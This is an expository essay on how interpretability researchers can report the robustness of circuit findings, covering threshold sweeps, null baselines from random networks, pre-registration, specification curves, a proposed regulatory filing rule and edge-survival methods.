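When a finding is based on ten prompt templates, readers can allow for that only if the paper mentions it. A circuit diagram alone doesn't show whether a slightly higher threshold would have halved the circuit's size, or whether a random network would have produced a similar circuit. Researchers often have this information already, or could get it by rerunning their code.

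### What to include

Readers can check a finding that depends on a threshold if the report gives:

1. The threshold, the reason for choosing it, and whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing the results.
2. The findings at several thresholds on either side of the chosen one.
3. How often each edge or relation reappears when the researchers resample the data, for example in 100 bootstrap runs. If the claim is about new templates, they should resample templates rather than prompts.
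4. The number of findings the same pipeline returns on a null baseline at the same threshold.
5. Results for circuits of equal size, alongside any that mix sizes.
6. The number of runs that crashed or returned nothing, for each setting.

Repeating a test at neighbouring thresholds can show which part of a claim is stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of the threshold τ between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶ and picked one for each model, then repeated their main test at the values just above and below it. Circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but their measure of how well condition-specific edges transfer changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. Readers can therefore rely on the claim about transfer much more than on the number of edges.

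Reports should break down empty runs because they can change what the remaining runs represent. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the grid was divided equally among four metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how removing a circuit affects the output, lost only 0.3% of its specifications, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone, lost 77.9%, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the circuits behind the headline figures. Mahale did not repair the search objective that crashed on all 220 of its runs, because the software was part of what the study was testing.

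### An invented example

Suppose researchers search an SAE for related latents, then run the same pipeline on several random networks. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Threshold | Relations in trained model | Average in random networks | Estimated false share | Estimated number learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 900 | 600 | 67% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 240 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 78 |

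The estimated false share is the random networks' average divided by the trained model's count.

At 0.3, the researchers can say that the model has learned about 300 more relations than a random network, but they shouldn't claim that it has learned all 900, because two out of three are probably spurious and they can't tell which. At 0.5, they can publish the 300 as candidates for ablation, with a warning that about 60 are probably spurious. At 0.7, they can discuss individual relations with some confidence, but they shouldn't say that the model has only 80, because the results at 0.5 suggest that it has learned about 160 more.

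The false share is also an average over the whole list, and the relations closest to the threshold are usually the most likely to be spurious. Between 0.3 and 0.5 there are 600 relations in the trained model and 540 in the random ones, so about 90% of the trained model's relations in that range are spurious. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the counts are 220 and 58, which gives about 26%. A relation that scores 0.51 is therefore more likely to be spurious than the 20% average for its list.

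These estimates assume that the trained model produces as many spurious relations as the random networks, which could easily be wrong. If training squeezes the latents into fewer dimensions, for example, the trained model will have more chance opposites than the random networks, and the estimated false share will be too low. Shuffled weights and freshly drawn weights may also give different counts, so researchers should report which they used.

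"False" here means only that the relation would probably have appeared without training. It can still be a correct finding about the text, like the link between "Los" and "Angeles". A relation that never appears in a random network could still have the wrong label or play no part in the model's output.

The average of 2 is also uncertain if it comes from only a few random networks. With five networks, it is based on ten relations in total. If these occurred independently, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.7, and the false share from about 1% to 5%. Relations that share a latent tend to appear together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

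Researchers who pick a threshold after seeing this table may pick one where the random networks scored low by chance. They can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of data and random networks and reporting the counts from a separate set.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, design and analysis plan before running it, usually on a website that dates the entry. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) adapts this practice, common in psychology, to natural language processing.

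Some interpretability researchers now record their thresholds in advance using git, software that keeps a dated history of changes to files. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) recorded six predictions for each model, with a passing threshold for each prediction, before computing any results on the held-out data. It then reported every outcome, including the misses. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a threshold in advance stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

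A good record separates tests that failed to measure anything from tests that passed or failed. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), Mahale lists each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. Mahale drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run, then logged every later change to the plan, with its date and whether the affected result was already known.

A pre-registered study can include unplanned analyses if readers can tell which ones they are. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives every analysis one of several labels. "Pre-registered" means the researchers froze the thresholds before the run. "Rule before running" means they thought of the analysis later but wrote down its decision rule before seeing the result. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) also separates its planned experiments from dated additions and from controls added during revision.

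A plan frozen in advance shows that the researchers didn't choose the threshold to fit the result, though the threshold may still be a bad one. This is most useful when the result is the one they wanted. The plan also needs a trustworthy date. Anyone making a git commit can set its date, so an entry on a public registry is stronger evidence than a private commit history published later.

### Specification curves

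A table of thresholds covers only one analysis choice. Researchers can cover many with multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016. *IPMAN* (2026) describes the original idea as repeating an analysis on every version of the data that reasonable processing choices could produce.

One way to plot the results is a specification curve. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes the procedure as defining the set of reasonable specifications, plotting their estimates in order, and showing the choices behind each one. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 over 50 specifications. The upper part of the plot shows 50 points rising from left to right. Below them, each possible setting has its own row, with a mark under every point that used it. If the marks for zero ablation all fall at the left end, readers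 can see that this ablation goes with the low scores.

Mahale's results were descriptive claims rather than numbers, so the plot in *Explanation Multiplicity* orders them by how common they are. Each claim is a step whose width is the share of specifications that led to it. The marks for random seeds show no pattern, which fits the finding that the seed barely affected the claims.

*IPMAN* distinguishes an estimate-centric reading of such plots, which focuses on the spread of results, from a specification-centric one, which asks how particular choices lead to particular results. Researchers in the field mostly prefer the specification-centric reading, but *IPMAN* argues that current plots don't support it well. The distinction matters because specifications are chosen by someone, not sampled at random, so if 80% of them support a claim, that doesn't give the claim an 80% chance of being true.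 Mahale calculated no p-values across specifications for this reason.

### A pass mark for agreement

Mahale also proposes a rule for organisations that file claims about circuits with a regulator. The organisation would:

1. List every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish fixed code that turns a circuit into a claim.
3. Run the specifications and calculate π*, the share of them that support the most common claim.
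4. File the claim only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreement it has declared acceptable.
5. Report π*, the flip rate, the share of empty runs for each setting, and a breakdown of any pooled result.

Mahale tested tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The indirect object claim had a π* of 41.1% and failed at all three. Even the vaguest version, which allowed only two possible claims, reached a π* of 72.9%.

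This rule is useful because the regulator doesn't have to decide which ablation or metric is correct. But its loosest tolerance is too high. If 80% of specifications support one claim and 20% support another, two analysts who choose specifications at random will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Mahale's pre-registered test counted a flip rate above 20% as instability, so a claim could pass the filing rule but fail that test. A tolerance of 10% would keep the flip rate below 20%.

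The rule also excludes empty runs from the calculation of π*. If 95 of 100 specifications returned nothing and the other five agreed, π* would be 100%. The organisation would have to report the 95 empty runs, but those runs wouldn't prevent it from filing.

The more serious gap is that the rule requires no null baseline. In Mahale's study, random circuits with 1,000 or more edges all produced the same claim, so a grid of such circuits would pass the rule at any tolerance.

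### Keeping the edges that recur

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. When they combined three samples this way, accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

Keeping only the edges that appear in every condition can greatly reduce a circuit's accuracy. In one study, the edges common to all five word-frequency conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Using the edges found in at least three conditions closed nearly all of the gap to the full circuit in the four larger models.

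For example, suppose each run on the A-or-B network keeps either A's edge or B's edge, with equal probability. Over five runs, one edge must appear at least three times, so a majority rule keeps exactly one of them and the circuit works. A rule that requires an edge to appear in all five runs loses both edges 94% of the time. With three interchangeable edges, even the majority rule loses all of them about 37% of the time. Researchers who use a majority rule should therefore test the resulting circuit and publish how often each edge appeared, not just which edges passed.

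Parekh's CIRCUS applies a similar idea to thresholds. An edge is "core" if it survives every threshold setting, "contingent" if it survives at least half but not all, and "noise" if it survives fewer. In one analysis with three settings, 2.5% of edges were core and 73% were noise.

Surviving every threshold in an ordinary sweep is weak evidence that an edge is robust. If raising a threshold only removes edges, the core, meaning the edges that survive every setting, is the same as the circuit at the strictest setting. With three settings of this kind, the core matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 of Parekh's test prompts for Gemma 2 2B. With nine settings, some of which loosened the node threshold while tightening the edge threshold, it matched on only eight.

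Even then, an edge's survival doesn't measure its importance. In the three-setting analysis, the rank correlation between survival and estimated ablation effect was only 0.29. Calling edges that survive less often "noise" is also too strong, because an edge with an interchangeable partner may survive in only half the runs. Parekh notes that the scores don't control the false discovery rate.

### Workflows and guidelines

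*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader workflow in which researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They then report how much error the chosen explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is and how it compares with a null baseline. If several circuits fit equally well, they report the whole set. They also state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

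The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks researchers to report fragile findings as well as robust ones. It measures sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. If a circuit's faithfulness is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 under three settings, its sensitivity is 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12. Trying more settings can widen the gap between the highest and lowest results but never narrow it, so a finding may look more robust simply because researchers tried fewer settings. Researchers should therefore report the number of settings they tried along with the score.

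*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for the field to develop its own auditing guidelines. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The paper proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, then turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Early examples include running methods on null baselines, reporting negative cases and testing several kinds of prompt. The platform doesn't yet have an established community of users, and the paper warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

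The proposals ask for quite different things:

| Proposal | What researchers repeat | Null baseline | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale's filing rule | The search, under every declared specification | Not required | A declared share of specifications must agree |
| Majority rule | The search, on new samples | Not required | An edge must appear in most runs |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The analysis, over data, seeds or settings | Required | None for the whole report |
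| Lan and colleagues | Parts of the study, with new seeds, prompts and metrics | Suggested | Not yet agreed |

A majority rule is the easiest to adopt but covers only variation between runs. The filing rule is the only one that can reject a whole claim because it depends on the analyst's choices. Adding a null baseline would fix its largest weakness.

### Cost and exploratory work

Some of these checks add very little computation. Methods such as EAP score every edge once, so researchers can try another threshold without rescoring the edges. CIRCUS added 5.5% to the running time of a single attribution graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can reuse stored activations for a bootstrap.

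ACDC findings are harder to test because every new threshold, sample or random network needs another search. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, or roughly ten per circuit, and say that this limited how many samples and thresholds they could try. At that rate, the 20 random networks needed for a test at the 5% level would add about 200 GPU-hours to a single finding. Mahale says that measuring agreement takes little compute compared with the sweep that produced the circuits, but a company with one circuit would have to run that sweep first. Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing may take too much compute for the largest models.

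Automation could reduce the human labour of checking robustness, though not the computation. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used AI agents to evaluate 30 pieces of interpretability research produced by humans and AI systems. Their checklist covered whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the results could be reproduced and whether they held in other settings.

Researchers doing exploratory work have to be free to try thresholds until something interesting appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its framework, which is reasonable as long as an exploratory paper presents its result as an idea to test. The exemption should end once the paper calls the edges a mechanism. Researchers can also keep a record without committing to a fixed plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* describes a proposal for qualitative studies in which researchers update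 the plan as they go.

### Choosing the specifications

The share of specifications that support a claim depends on which ones the analyst includes. Suppose 60 out of 100 support it. If the analyst adds 100 slight variations on those 60 that also support the claim, the share rises to 80% with no new evidence. An opponent of the claim could lower the share by adding variations on the other 40.

Mahale's requirement to cite a published source for each setting makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since researchers have published plenty of poor settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a similar limit because researchers can still define the task to favour their preferred explanation, though they have to disclose the definition.

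Removing bad specifications can make a finding look more robust or less robust. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses from social science, keeping only the specifications that fit a stated set of causal assumptions. One fragile result still looked fragile. Another had looked unstable only because of specifications that the assumptions didn't support. The third had been judged fragile, and the re-examination reversed that verdict.

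For circuits, researchers could decide which ablations to use before the run and group them by the question each is meant to answer. They could then report how well the results agree within each group, where disagreement is harder to justify.

### Stable but wrong

Repeating an analysis repeats its systematic errors. For example, the same false interactions appeared in separately trained networks. Comparing the result with a null baseline reveals some of these errors, but not that a metric measures the wrong thing.

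Lan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers report that certain components do the reasoning, based on how much each one raises the probability of the label "urgent". Auditors repeat the experiment with new random seeds and equivalent prompts and find effects of about the same size. But when they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several of the components have almost no effect, or a negative one, so the auditors reject the claim.
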